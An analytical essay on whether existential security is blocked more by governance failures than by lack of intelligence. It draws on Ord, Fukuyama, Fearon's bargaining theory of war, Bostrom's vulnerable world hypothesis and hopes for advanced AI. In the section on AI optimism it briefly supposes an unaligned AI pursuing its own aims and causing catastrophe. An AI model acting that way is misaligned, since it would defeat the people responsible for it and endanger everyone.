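# Existential security as a problem of governance rather than of intelligence

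## What existential security means and what the governance claim says

Existential security is a state in which the risk of human extinction, or of other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, is low and stays low. The term in this sense comes from *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord. People who work on the worst dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and extreme climate change, use it to name their goal.

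People who write about existential security disagree about what prevents humanity from achieving it. One possibility is a capability bottleneck, meaning that humanity lacks the knowledge, technology or problem-solving ability to make itself safe. The obvious remedy would be more intelligence, including artificial intelligence. The other possibility is a governance bottleneck, meaning that experts already know measures that would work, but governments fail to agree on, fund, adopt or enforce them. The governance claim is that governance is the main obstacle. If it is right, more capable AI may improve safety less than its advocates promise.

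### Low, and staying low

Ord defines existential risks as those that "threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia would also count. Ord explicitly excludes new dark ages, however terrible, if humanity could eventually recover from them. A pandemic that killed tens of millions would fall well short of the definition. Almost everything we know about how governments handle such hazards comes from events less severe than existential catastrophes, so applying those lessons to existential risks requires an inference.

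Reaching existential security has two parts. Humanity has to get out of immediate danger, which Ord calls preserving its potential and compares to fighting the latest fire. It also has to build lasting safeguards, which he calls protecting its potential and compares to making sure fire never again poses a serious threat. Ord expects this second part to take major changes to norms and institutions.

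The lasting safeguards matter so much because even a small yearly risk accumulates. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is *r* in every year, independent of other years. The chance of surviving *T* years is then (1 − *r*)^*T*. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, but only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years.

| Constant yearly risk | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years |
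|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.0045% |
| 0.05% | 95.1% | 60.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Suppose an invention halves the 0.1% annual risk. The chance of surviving 1,000 years rises from 37% to 61%, but the remaining risk continues, and over 2,000 years the chance of survival is again 37%. By contrast, Ord gives an example in which the risk is 1% in the first century and drops by a tenth in each century after that (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on). The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is then a little over 90%. A constant risk could also leave a high chance of survival if it were small enough. One chance in 100 trillion per year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

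A technology that permanently removed a hazard would also lower the risk in every later century, so the arithmetic doesn't prove that institutions matter more than inventions. Ord's list of actions that reduce risk across many periods includes a better understanding of the risks, alongside institutions and a more prudent civilisation. The arithmetic does count against relying on a single fix for a single hazard, since other hazards continue and new ones may arrive, and someone has to keep noticing and dealing with them. Ord thinks humanity currently lacks the "maturity, coordination and foresight" for that. Coordination is a matter of governance, but foresight depends at least partly on knowledge, and Ord's account requires a good deal of foresight because an existential catastrophe allows no second try.

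### Two critics of the faith in intelligence

Alex Friedman (2026), a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, makes the governance claim about climate change in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*. Friedman imagines that in 2035, after $15 trillion of investment, engineers switch on a machine that seems able to solve any problem. They ask it how people can live longer and more prosperous lives. It tells them to decarbonise the economy, following a roadmap they have had since the early 2020s, costed at more than $6 trillion a year. It says it is only "reading your own research back to you". Friedman concludes that technology companies and their allies in government treat climate change as an information problem when it is a "willpower problem".

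The scene proves little by itself, since Friedman wrote the machine's lines. A real system might find a cheaper route than $6 trillion a year, and the price is presumably part of why governments hesitate. Friedman's answer is more about time than political will. Each year of delay uses up more of the carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. Beyond certain tipping points, the changes sustain themselves, so even nuclear fusion or room-temperature superconductors would come too late. That is a good reason not to wait for 2035, but it doesn't show that an earlier invention would be useless.

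Friedman's stronger evidence is that other countries went ahead without a miracle. Singapore taxes carbon. China has extended its emissions trading system to steel, cement and aluminium, and is building twice as much solar and wind capacity as all other countries combined. Uruguay runs its grid almost entirely on renewables. The United States had access to the same science, but Friedman concedes that its "calcified" politics make a carbon tax or a new grid hard to achieve. That diagnosis is more specific than a shortage of willpower. People within a country want different things, and even a tax that leaves most of them better off has losers, who vote and lobby.

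The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes a broader argument in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, an essay of October 2025. The essay is about economic growth and public services and does not discuss existential risk, so applying it to that debate extends the argument beyond its original subject. Fukuyama's thesis is that intelligence is not the "binding constraint" on growth, meaning the input whose shortage limits the result however much of everything else is available. Fukuyama points out that people today already have more cognitive ability between them than at any earlier time.

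Fukuyama gives several reasons why growth is limited, only one of which is about governance. The planet has finite land, water and energy. Physical products improve through a long process of trying, failing and modifying, which simulation cannot replace. The governance reason is politics, which he illustrates with a city's water supply. An engineer at a leading AI company had suggested that general AI would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replies that everybody knows what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay more for water, unionised workers fear losing their jobs to automation, and shopkeepers don't want their streets torn up. The finance minister has other priorities. In many poor countries, armed "water mafias" buy water where it is cheap and resell it at extortionate prices. Fukuyama says a superintelligent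 machine might understand these obstacles but would still have no way of overcoming them.

Fukuyama's water example is persuasive about water but less so about what a machine could contribute. He ends it by saying that the missing piece is "an implementation plan" for a particular city. Making that plan is cognitive work, since it involves deciding which workers to compensate, which streets to dig up first and how to spread the cost. A capable system might do this well even if it could not disarm the mafias.

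The water case also differs from the existential one in two ways. A city that fails this year can try again or copy its neighbour, but nobody can do that after an existential catastrophe. The city's conflict is also mostly distributive, between winners and losers under one government. Preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic requires separate states to act together with no government above them, which is if anything harder.

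In *The Thermodynamics of Dogma*, an essay for Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, Lee Chor Pharn (2026) argues that once intelligence becomes abundant, the harder question is whether a society can still coordinate attention and action. On this account, knowledge could well have been the bottleneck in the past, but governance would replace it as machines make knowledge abundant.

An objection that works against narrow AI may fail against general AI. Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task. A clear example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program Fukuyama mentions, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Such a system adds to what people know, but people still have to do the politics. General AI is a system able to do most cognitive work, and superintelligence is such a system far beyond human ability. Such systems might act on governance directly by drafting treaties, finding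 compromises and checking whether other parties keep their promises. Optimists expect a great deal from this, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that takes rapid AI progress very seriously, claims only that a superintelligence with the right aims could solve some of the coming challenges, not all of them.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that safety is "really a governance problem" can mean at least three things:

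1. The weak claim: governments leave known, useful safety measures unused.
2. The comparative claim: at present, better governance would buy more safety than better knowledge would.
3. The strong claim: more intelligence would barely improve safety at all.

The strong claim is that marginal returns to intelligence are close to zero, meaning that adding more intelligence while everything else stays fixed barely improves the result.

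An example with invented numbers shows how the claims differ. The world's knowledge of how to protect itself scores 0.8 out of 1, and its governance, meaning its ability to put that knowledge into practice, scores 0.4. If safety is the product of the two scores, it is 0.32. Raising governance by 0.1 lifts safety to 0.40, while raising knowledge by 0.1 lifts it to 0.36. The gain from governance is twice as large, so the comparative claim is true, but knowledge still helps, so the strong claim is false. If safety instead equals the lower score, it is 0.4, and no amount of extra knowledge raises it. Governance is a binding constraint in the strict sense only in this second case. The weak claim is true in both cases, so evidence for it doesn't show which case is real.

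Even the second world assumes that knowledge leaves governance alone, and there are at least two ways in which it might not. New knowledge can make a measure cheaper. A government that would spend three billion on a safeguard and refuses to spend five will adopt it once research brings the price down to two, with exactly the same politicians in office. New technology can also go around an obstacle. If a cheap household filter made dirty water safe, a city could leave its old pipes in the ground, and the union and the finance minister would have much less to block. (The water sellers would probably still object.)

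Friedman's examples support the weak claim for climate change, while the title and the imagined machine suggest the strong claim. Fukuyama's phrase "binding constraint", taken literally, is the strong claim about growth. But Fukuyama also accepts that AI will bring huge productivity gains, which could not happen if extra intelligence achieved nothing, so the essay reads better as a version of the comparative claim.

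### The trouble with "political will"

Explanations like Friedman's "willpower" have a poor reputation among people who study reform. *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) quotes Linn Hammergren's complaint that political will is "never defined except by its absence". The explanation easily becomes circular, because a government's failure to act is both what the lack of will is supposed to explain and the only evidence for that lack. No observation could then show the explanation to be false. *Where does political will come from?* (Developmental Leadership Program, 2018) describes such an explanation as "a turn of phrase masquerading as an explanation".

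"Lack of political will" is also a convenient excuse. An experienced policymaker had listened for years to people blaming politicians when their programmes failed. He told Heather Marquette, who studies development at the University of Birmingham, that his children knew he never wanted to hear the phrase at home.

"Lack of will" usually refers to something more specific. Pedley (2024), in *Understanding change as politics not political will*, a note for the British government, describes two districts in Ghana where teacher absence was a problem. In one, the district's chief executive and the sitting member of parliament were rivals for their party's nomination. The chief executive put effort into classroom blocks, which voters can see, and neglected the invisible work of holding teachers to account. In the other district, there was little such rivalry, politicians and education officials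 worked together, and far fewer teachers were absent. Saying that the first district lacked will would be accurate enough, but it would not explain why the chief executive neglected teacher absence. Transparency International's *The drivers of political will* also warns that what outsiders take for unwillingness may be a government's lack of capacity to carry out the reform.

Post and colleagues try to rescue the concept of political will by defining it. They say it exists when a sufficient set of decision makers, sharing an understanding of a problem on the formal agenda, is committed to supporting a solution that they all regard as potentially effective. An observer can look for signs of each component before the outcome is known, such as money committed, penalties written into the law and staff assigned to carry it out, so the definition avoids the circularity. It also blurs Friedman's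 contrast between willpower and information. Two of the components, the shared understanding of the problem and the belief in a solution, depend on what people know, so better information could create political will.

Political will here means only the willingness of those in power to accept the sacrifices a measure requires. Budgets, laws and votes are evidence of it, but failure alone doesn't show that it was lacking.

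### Three questions for the evidence

*Did people know of an affordable, working measure and leave it unused?* This question tests the weak claim, and the answer depends mostly on what counts as "affordable" and "working". A measure that worked in a pilot project may fail at full scale, and one that a rich country can afford may be too expensive for a poor one. Hindsight can also mislead, since a precaution that looks obvious after a disaster may have been one of fifty candidates beforehand. If nobody had a working measure, or nobody could pay for it, the bottleneck was capability.

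If countries with the same knowledge got different results, something besides knowledge was at work. Pedley gives a small example from Sierra Leone, where several city councils tried to collect more property tax. In Makeni, collection stalled because the council would not challenge powerful interests or give up its opportunities for patronage. To encourage people to pay voluntarily, the council in Bo set clear rules for assessing the tax, let people object, and explained on a weekly radio programme where the money went. Both cities knew how to tax property. Comparisons between whole countries are harder to interpret, because countries also differ in wealth, geography and luck. They often have only roughly the same knowledge, since published papers spread between countries more easily than the skill to use them. And even where results differ widely between countries, new knowledge might still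 greatly improve results in all of them.

*Did results change when knowledge or technology changed while institutions did not?* This is the question that bears on the strong claim. If a new vaccine or a cheaper energy source reduced the danger under the same governments and treaties, then extra intelligence did help, and the strong claim is false for that hazard. Clean cases are rare, because institutions seldom stay the same for long and a new technology often changes the politics around it. Past advances came from human researchers, lately with help from narrow AI. If those advances did little for safety, that would be strong evidence against expecting much from more research of this kind, but weaker evidence against expecting much from a general AI that could also work on the politics.

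## Theory: why known dangers can go unmanaged

A government can know how to reduce a danger and want it reduced, yet still have good reasons of its own to do nothing. Economists and political scientists have several explanations for this, with different implications for how much extra intelligence would help.

### Ten countries and a safeguard

Reducing a global danger protects every country, including those that paid nothing. Economists call a benefit like this a global public good. Suppose that each of ten countries can provide one unit of safety, which costs the provider 1 and gives every country, the provider included, a benefit worth 0.2. The world gets back 2 for every 1 it spends. The choice looks different from inside a single country:

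| Other countries that provide | Payoff if this country provides | Payoff if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

A country is better off by 0.8 if it doesn't provide, whatever the others do. So none of them provides, and each gets 0 when each could have had 1. This is a coordination failure, in which countries acting on their own incentives reach an outcome worse for all of them than one they could have reached together.

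Understanding these payoffs better would not change any country's decision, because no country in the example has made a mistake. Research could change a decision only by revising the payoffs, for instance by showing that the danger was much greater than people thought and that a unit of safety was actually worth 1.2 to the country providing it.

An invention can also change these payoffs. If it cuts the cost of a unit to 0.15, a country gains 0.05 by providing one even when no other country does. This removes the dilemma, so countries don't need to trust each other or sign an agreement. But it requires an 85% fall in cost.

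Smaller improvements are less reliable, and can even make the world less safe if the countries can sign a treaty. Suppose that members promise to provide their units, and that they all stop once too few remain for the members to gain. At the original cost of 1, five members only break even, while six gain 0.2 each. A treaty of six is stable, because if one member quits, the others stop too and it loses its 0.2. A seventh member would do better to quit, since the other six would carry on without it. The world therefore gets six units of safety and a total gain of 6. Now suppose an invention halves the cost to 0.5. Three members are then enough to make a treaty worthwhile, so by the same reasoning any larger one shrinks to three. The world gets only three units of safety, and the total gain falls to 4.5 even though each unit is cheaper.

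This result depends on countries having no other way to enforce their promises to each other. Trade penalties or concern for reputation could sustain a larger treaty. Some hazards also have a threshold at which disaster strikes, which gives countries a stronger reason to ensure that their combined effort is enough. Even so, halving the price of a safeguard would not necessarily lead countries to build more of it.

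### Five kinds of public good

The ten-country example assumes that safety is the sum of every country's efforts. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts global public goods by how countries' efforts combine, and some of these goods pose a quite different difficulty.

| Type | Example | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Whether one capable country, or a small group, does the job |
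| Weakest link | Eradicating a disease | The country that does least |
| Aggregate effort | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | The total of all countries' efforts |
| Mutual restraint | Not testing or using nuclear weapons | Whether every country that could do it holds back |
| Coordination | A common format for reporting outbreaks | Whether countries settle on the same choice |

Extra intelligence probably helps most with dangers that a single best effort can prevent. A large country in the path of an asteroid would pay for its own defence even if everyone else got the protection free, so the remaining problems are mostly detection and engineering. Even the best laboratory can't eradicate a disease while the virus still circulates in one country. Research helps if it makes the job easier for the weakest health system, for example with a vaccine that needs no refrigeration, but it does little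 about a government that turns vaccinators away.

Mutual restraint may need no new safeguard. Each country needs confidence that the others are also holding back, so the useful technology is for verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement do what they promised. Better sensors and better analysis of satellite images could help a good deal, provided that countries accept inspection. Coordination in Barrett's sense is the easy case, because once countries share a standard, none of them gains by abandoning it. This sense is much narrower than the one in "coordination failure".

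An invention can also move a hazard from one type to another. Limiting warming by cutting emissions depends on the total cut by all countries, but a country that could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could act alone. Other countries might object to the resulting weather, and the world would then have a problem of mutual restraint.

### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

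War is a puzzling failure of mutual restraint because it destroys things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) illustrates this with two countries dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with a 50% chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

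More generally, suppose country A would win a war with probability *p*, and that fighting would cause A losses equal to a fraction *a* of what is at stake and B losses equal to a fraction *b*. If neither country likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This range is as wide as the two losses added together. Both sides would lose nearly everything in a nuclear war, so there should be an enormous range of deals that both prefer to fighting one.

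Fearon doubts that indivisible disputes explain why states sometimes fail to find a peaceful bargain. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a quarrel over which prince would take the Spanish throne. In principle the candidates could have taken turns, but domestic politics, rather than the nature of the throne, ruled that out.

He takes private information more seriously. Countries know things about their own armies and willingness to fight that their rivals don't. If both are sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Talking may not correct this, because each gets a better deal by sounding stronger or more determined than it is, so neither has reason to believe the other. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign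 secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a country has to do something that a bluffer wouldn't risk, such as mobilising its troops, and that can bring on the war.

Better analysis might work out what a government won't admit from budgets, troop movements and satellite images. Fearon suggests that the difficulty of reasoning about something as complicated as a war may cause more disagreement about military strength than secrets do. If secrets were often the cause, leaders would take a rival's stubbornness as a sign that it was stronger than they had thought, but he knows of no clear case in which they did.

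But the effect of better analysis depends a lot on who gets it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50-50 if it attacked at once. On Fearon's dollar figures, Russia would have held out for nearly $80 and Japan for $30, which together is more than there was to share. Japan's estimate was more accurate because its intelligence service was far better, but it couldn't convince the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. The two might have found a deal if Russia had been equally well informed, but better information on Japan's side alone did not help prevent the war.

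Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit all sides but fails because none can trust the others to keep it. He describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but who would each most prefer to shoot the other in the back. Both understand their situation, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot, because the victim would be dead and unable to punish the cheat.

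A large advantage to striking first puts states in the same position. Suppose that attacking first raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to either side, so a peaceful split would have to give each side at least $55, or $110 in total. Fearon doubts that real crises are this stark. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make the other causes of war more dangerous.

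He thinks shifts in power are a more common cause of trouble. To illustrate his model with invented numbers, suppose two countries dispute a territory that yields $100 a year, and each values next year's income at 90% of this year's. The whole stream is worth $1,000. One country has a 70% chance of winning a war today but only a 40% chance from next year on, and a war would cost it $200. Fighting now is worth $500 to it. If it waits, its rival might let it have the full $100 this year, but from next year the rival will offer only what the weakened country could get by fighting, which is worth $200 next year and $180 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most $280, so the declining country attacks.

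Both countries know that a permanent split, with $60 a year for the declining country and $40 for its rival, would leave them both better off than war. But the rival cannot commit to keep accepting $40 once it is strong enough to demand $80.

Cleverer analysts on both sides would foresee the shift in power more clearly, but war would be just as rational. Some inventions, such as weapons that favour the defender, could help by changing the situation. Fearon also notes that the rising country may benefit from giving up part of its new strength if it can do so reliably. But new technology may also cause the shift in power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence. It argues that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds.

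### Inventions that might require a sheriff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), thinks humanity may one day invent something it can't survive without far stronger government. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

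That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely, so that many actors act in their own interest and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

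Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This threshold is lower than the one for existential catastrophe. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom illustrates the need for governance by imagining that physics had allowed anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Among billions of people, some would do it, and hundreds of cities might be destroyed. The threat of punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die, and nobody could confiscate all the world's glass. Bostrom concludes that only extremely effective policing, which catches people while they are still preparing, could protect civilisation from such an invention. If a technology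 strongly rewarded whichever state struck first, policing individuals would not help, and the world would need an authority able to restrain states.

Knowledge still matters a great deal in his account. He also describes a technology whose hidden flaw leads even well-coordinated governments to misjudge its danger and use it. American scientists predicted that the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. A similar mistake about a more dangerous technology would be a failure of capability, and the remedy is better science.

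A vulnerability can also end when somebody invents an affordable protection against it. Bostrom therefore recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, but he doesn't think this is enough by itself, because an adequate defence against some weapons may come very late or never. Applying more intelligence to everything at once would bring both the black balls and the protections sooner.

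The obvious objection to intensive policing is that it could be as bad as the catastrophes it is meant to prevent. Bostrom illustrates such policing by imagining everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones, while software checks the recordings for suspicious acts. At about $140 per person, it would cost less than 1% of world output a year. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never let anyone try an alternative. Under Ord's definition, an inescapable dystopia is itself an existential catastrophe.

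Bostrom does not judge whether such powers would be desirable overall. He claims only that the chance of a black ball is a reason in favour of them, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. There might be only a few days between a dangerous discovery and its misuse, which is too little time to set up reliable policing, so the argument favours building the system before anyone knows whether the world needs it. He considers keeping it mostly switched off until the need is clear, but admits that even this could make oppression more likely.

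### Winners, losers and a powerful few

The ten-country example and Fearon's model both treat a country as a single player. Fearon admits that this leaves out a case he considers very important in practice, in which leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Some political scientists think the same simplification has misled people about climate change.

In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger (2018) review statistics, archives and interviews with elites, and find the evidence for the free-riding explanation weak for such an influential theory. They argue that if free-riding were the main obstacle, governments would adjust their climate policies to match what others do, and would do nothing without an agreement to limit free-riding. They find support for neither prediction. Their own explanation is distributive conflict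 between a policy's winners and losers, which persists even when governments can coordinate. A carbon tax lowers the value of a country's coal mines, so the mines' owners and workers would have reason to oppose it even if every other government had agreed to the same tax.

Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg (2023), in a *Comment* on the paper, object that standard models of collective action make neither of these predictions, so the tests provide no evidence about free-riding. The ten-country example supports their objection. In that example, a country loses 0.8 by providing its unit whether none or all nine of the others provide theirs, so it has no reason to match anyone. And if one country were large enough to gain 1.2 from its own unit, it would act without any treaty, though the world would still get far too little safety. Aklin and Mildenberger's (2023) reply, *The Persistent Absence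 of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, seems from its title to concede little.

Kennard and Schnakenberg seem right about the logic, but a theory compatible with both action and inaction needs other evidence to support it. Public opinion is one possible source. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten major carbon-emitting countries on how the public responds to conditional pledges, in which a government promises to act if others do. Such experiments can show whether voters think of climate policy as a bargain between countries, but governments negotiate the treaties and may reason differently.

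If the obstacle is distributive conflict, new technology has a different effect than in the ten-country example. Cheaper solar power doesn't benefit coal owners, but it creates solar owners and workers with opposing interests, and it lowers the policy's cost for everyone else. New technology may also help politicians avoid costly changes. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, warn that policymakers who lack the will for such changes could seize on a simple technical fix as "symbolic action". This warning doesn't establish how often that happens.

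Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk and the collapse of societies at Cambridge, puts even more weight on those who would lose from reform. In an interview in the Burlington Gazette, *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, he says that nuclear weapons, climate change and AI come from a very small number of secretive, wealthy and powerful groups. He names the military-industrial complex, the fossil fuel industry and big technology companies. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) quotes him describing the common source as "secretive, unchecked, power". Cremer and Kemp (2024) extend the criticism to their own field, arguing in *Democratising Risk* that its dominant approach is aligned with the interests of elites who contribute to the risk.

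On this view, much of the problem is that a few actors profit from a danger and everyone else lacks the power to stop them, so "coordination failure" is the wrong name for it. Kemp is more convincing about who builds warheads than about climate change, since billions of people buy fossil fuels and many of them vote against raising the price. Natural pandemics can also start without any powerful group causing them. The small number of actors could even be encouraging, because a regulator would have only a few organisations to watch.

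Kemp's diagnosis also conflicts with Bostrom's. If unchecked power produces the danger, a world authority with universal surveillance would be frightening to build. Extra intelligence would also not go to everyone equally, since the large technology companies on Kemp's list would presumably have the best AI first.

### Where a mediator helps

Even a very good mediator, human or machine, could not settle all of these problems. A mediator does best when the parties want roughly the same thing. Suppose two countries have to choose a format for reporting outbreaks, and each gets 5 if they choose the same one and nothing if they don't. The mediator only has to name a format. Neither country gains by departing from it, so nobody has to enforce the result.

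Research on groups gives some reason to expect more from help of this kind than from adding a brilliant member. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, think that "coordination" is too narrow a frame for such problems, and that people should also ask how well a group combines what its members know. They cite experiments in which small groups did a wide range of tasks, from brainstorming to negotiation. A single factor explained 43% of the variation in performance. How the members interacted, including whether they took roughly equal turns to speak, mattered more than how skilled each of them was. But Yang and Sandberg have in mind groups working toward common goals, whereas a coal company and a climate ministry have different ones.

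Fearon's disputes fall somewhere in between. Two governments may tell a mediator things in confidence that they wouldn't tell each other, though each still gains by exaggerating. With a commitment problem, the mediator may find a split that both sides like, but it may still fail because the mediator can't enforce it.

Distributive conflict is harder still to resolve. Suppose a coal company earns 30 a year under the present rules and would earn nothing under a new law that brings everyone else benefits worth 100. A deal is possible here too, since the winners could pay the company 40 a year and still come out ahead, but it is hard to carry out. The winners have to raise the money, and the company has to believe that the next government will keep paying. If most of the winners are people who haven't been born yet, they can't pay anything. Any settlement that includes the law then costs the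 company 30 a year, so it does better to refuse to negotiate and lobby against the law.

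## The case that advanced AI would bring safety

People who hope for a lot from advanced AI can accept most of the criticism of governments and still expect AI to make the world much safer, because technology can remove some political obstacles. For example, a coal company has little left to defend once other energy is so cheap that nobody buys coal. They think AI could make protection cheaper, give governments better advice, solve coordination problems, or even replace failing politics. All of these hopes assume that the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what the people responsible for it intend. An AI system that pursued other aims could itself cause an existential catastrophe.

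### Cheaper protection

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, is the best-known expression of the hope that AI will make safety easier to achieve. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has both inside knowledge of the technology and a commercial interest in this hope. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed.

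He expects such systems to help with climate change by improving clean energy, carbon removal and lab-grown meat. He accepts that technology isn't the only obstacle to progress, but thinks AI research could make cutting emissions "far less costly and disruptive", which would remove many of the objections to doing so.

Amodei's evidence comes mostly from biology, his former field. A very small number of researchers make the most important discoveries, often the same people more than once, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come much sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

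Some inventions would also reduce how much cooperation safety requires. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment every time they catch it. A one-time vaccine would be much easier to distribute, and releasing mosquitoes that can't carry the disease would take only "one or a few centralized actions". In Barrett's terms, these inventions would move malaria from a weakest-link problem towards a single-best-effort problem.

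AI could also make protection more affordable by making everyone richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) argued that humanity can already build technologies that could destroy it, but is still too poor to spend much on protecting itself. Faster growth could shorten this dangerous period and so improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raised near-term risk.

This argument assumes that cost is what stops people from adopting protection. Amodei himself observes that individuals adopt most health and consumer technologies, while the technologies that get held back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions. Mobile phones spread quickly through sub-Saharan Africa without philanthropic help. A household can likewise buy a cheap solar panel, but it can't buy a new national grid or an arms inspection. The argument is therefore strong for hazards that people can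 reduce by buying something, but much weaker for nuclear weapons, because governments don't usually keep their warheads to save money.

### Better advice for governments

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, hopes that an aligned superintelligence could advise humanity on the consequences of "world-scale decisions", help coordinate efforts to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. Fearon's account of war gives this hope some support. If leaders sometimes fight because they misjudge their chances, an adviser that both sides trusted could prevent some wars. It might have told the Russian government in 1904 that it was overestimating its chances against Japan.

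Less powerful systems might help here too. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests that AI could model the incentives that trap people in bad outcomes and identify ways out. It could also mediate between large groups, with every member talking to it directly. He thinks current AI is entirely capable of such mediation, and researchers have begun to test it.

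For AI advice to prevent war, leaders have to want it, and their rivals need advice that is about as good. Japan's better intelligence in 1904 did nothing to prevent the Russo-Japanese War. Leaders could also use AI advice to plan a war. *Promise or Peril?* (McCauley, 2026) expects AI to change how armed forces fight as well as how leaders decide to go to war.

Amodei is less hopeful about peace than about medicine. He sees no strong reason to believe that AI will "preferentially or structurally advance democracy and peace". AI can help both sides of a conflict, and it seems likely to improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats rely on.

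His proposed remedy is for a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI and stay ahead. It would secure its own supply of chips, block its adversaries' access to them, and use AI to achieve military superiority. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing number of countries in return for their support, until its rivals were better off joining than competing.

This is a plan for winning a contest, and it faces the commitment problem. A rival that expects the coalition to become overwhelmingly strong is in the position of Fearon's declining country, which does better to fight now than to wait. The promised benefits might persuade the rival to hold back, but only if it believes the coalition will still share them once nobody can force the coalition to. The Kroc Institute for International Peace Studies at the University of Notre Dame warns that a winner-takes-all approach to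 AI could increase the risk of later conflicts, and suggests that cooperative diplomacy might reduce it.

### Would smarter parties cooperate?

A bolder argument is that today's coordination problems are temporary. Mass democracy and the internet have already changed how governments work, and much smarter systems would presumably change them far more. On this view, it doesn't matter whether present institutions survive, as long as whatever replaces them makes good decisions. Humanity would have to manage its institutional problems for a few decades at most, until aligned systems far more competent than people took over most of that work. Aligning those systems would be largely a technical task.

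The argument is most convincing where governments fail to cooperate because cooperation is complicated. Nearly 200 governments negotiating over energy, trade and finance could combine concessions in far more ways than any team of diplomats could examine. A very capable AI system could search these combinations for one that every government prefers to no agreement, then draft the treaty and check whether the parties comply.

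Other failures don't come from a lack of intelligence. None of the countries in the ten-country example had made a mistake, and Fearon's gunslingers understood their situation. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an online essay, applies the same reasoning to a country that is about to build a superweapon. The country's rival might rather pay for a promise never to use the weapon than attack first, but nothing would make that promise believable.

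To solve this problem, AI would have to make promises enforceable, which may be possible. Aguirre describes research that aims to prove mathematically that a program has a certain property, for example that a person can shut it down. If this worked for complex systems, two governments might let software enforce a treaty, provided that both had inspected it and neither could secretly change it. But programmers can currently prove only simple properties of quite short programs, and the governments would have to let each other inspect the machines running the software. They would also need the system working before one of them gained a decisive advantage.

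### Replacing failing politics

The most radical argument is that if human institutions make mistakes too often for a world with nuclear weapons, and slow social progress can't be relied on to fix them, humanity needs a technological way out. For about 25 years after the Cold War, trade, prosperity and closer ties between national elites seemed to be making a great war much less likely. Much of that progress reversed within a decade, as Russia and China each concentrated power in one man and Russia invaded Ukraine.

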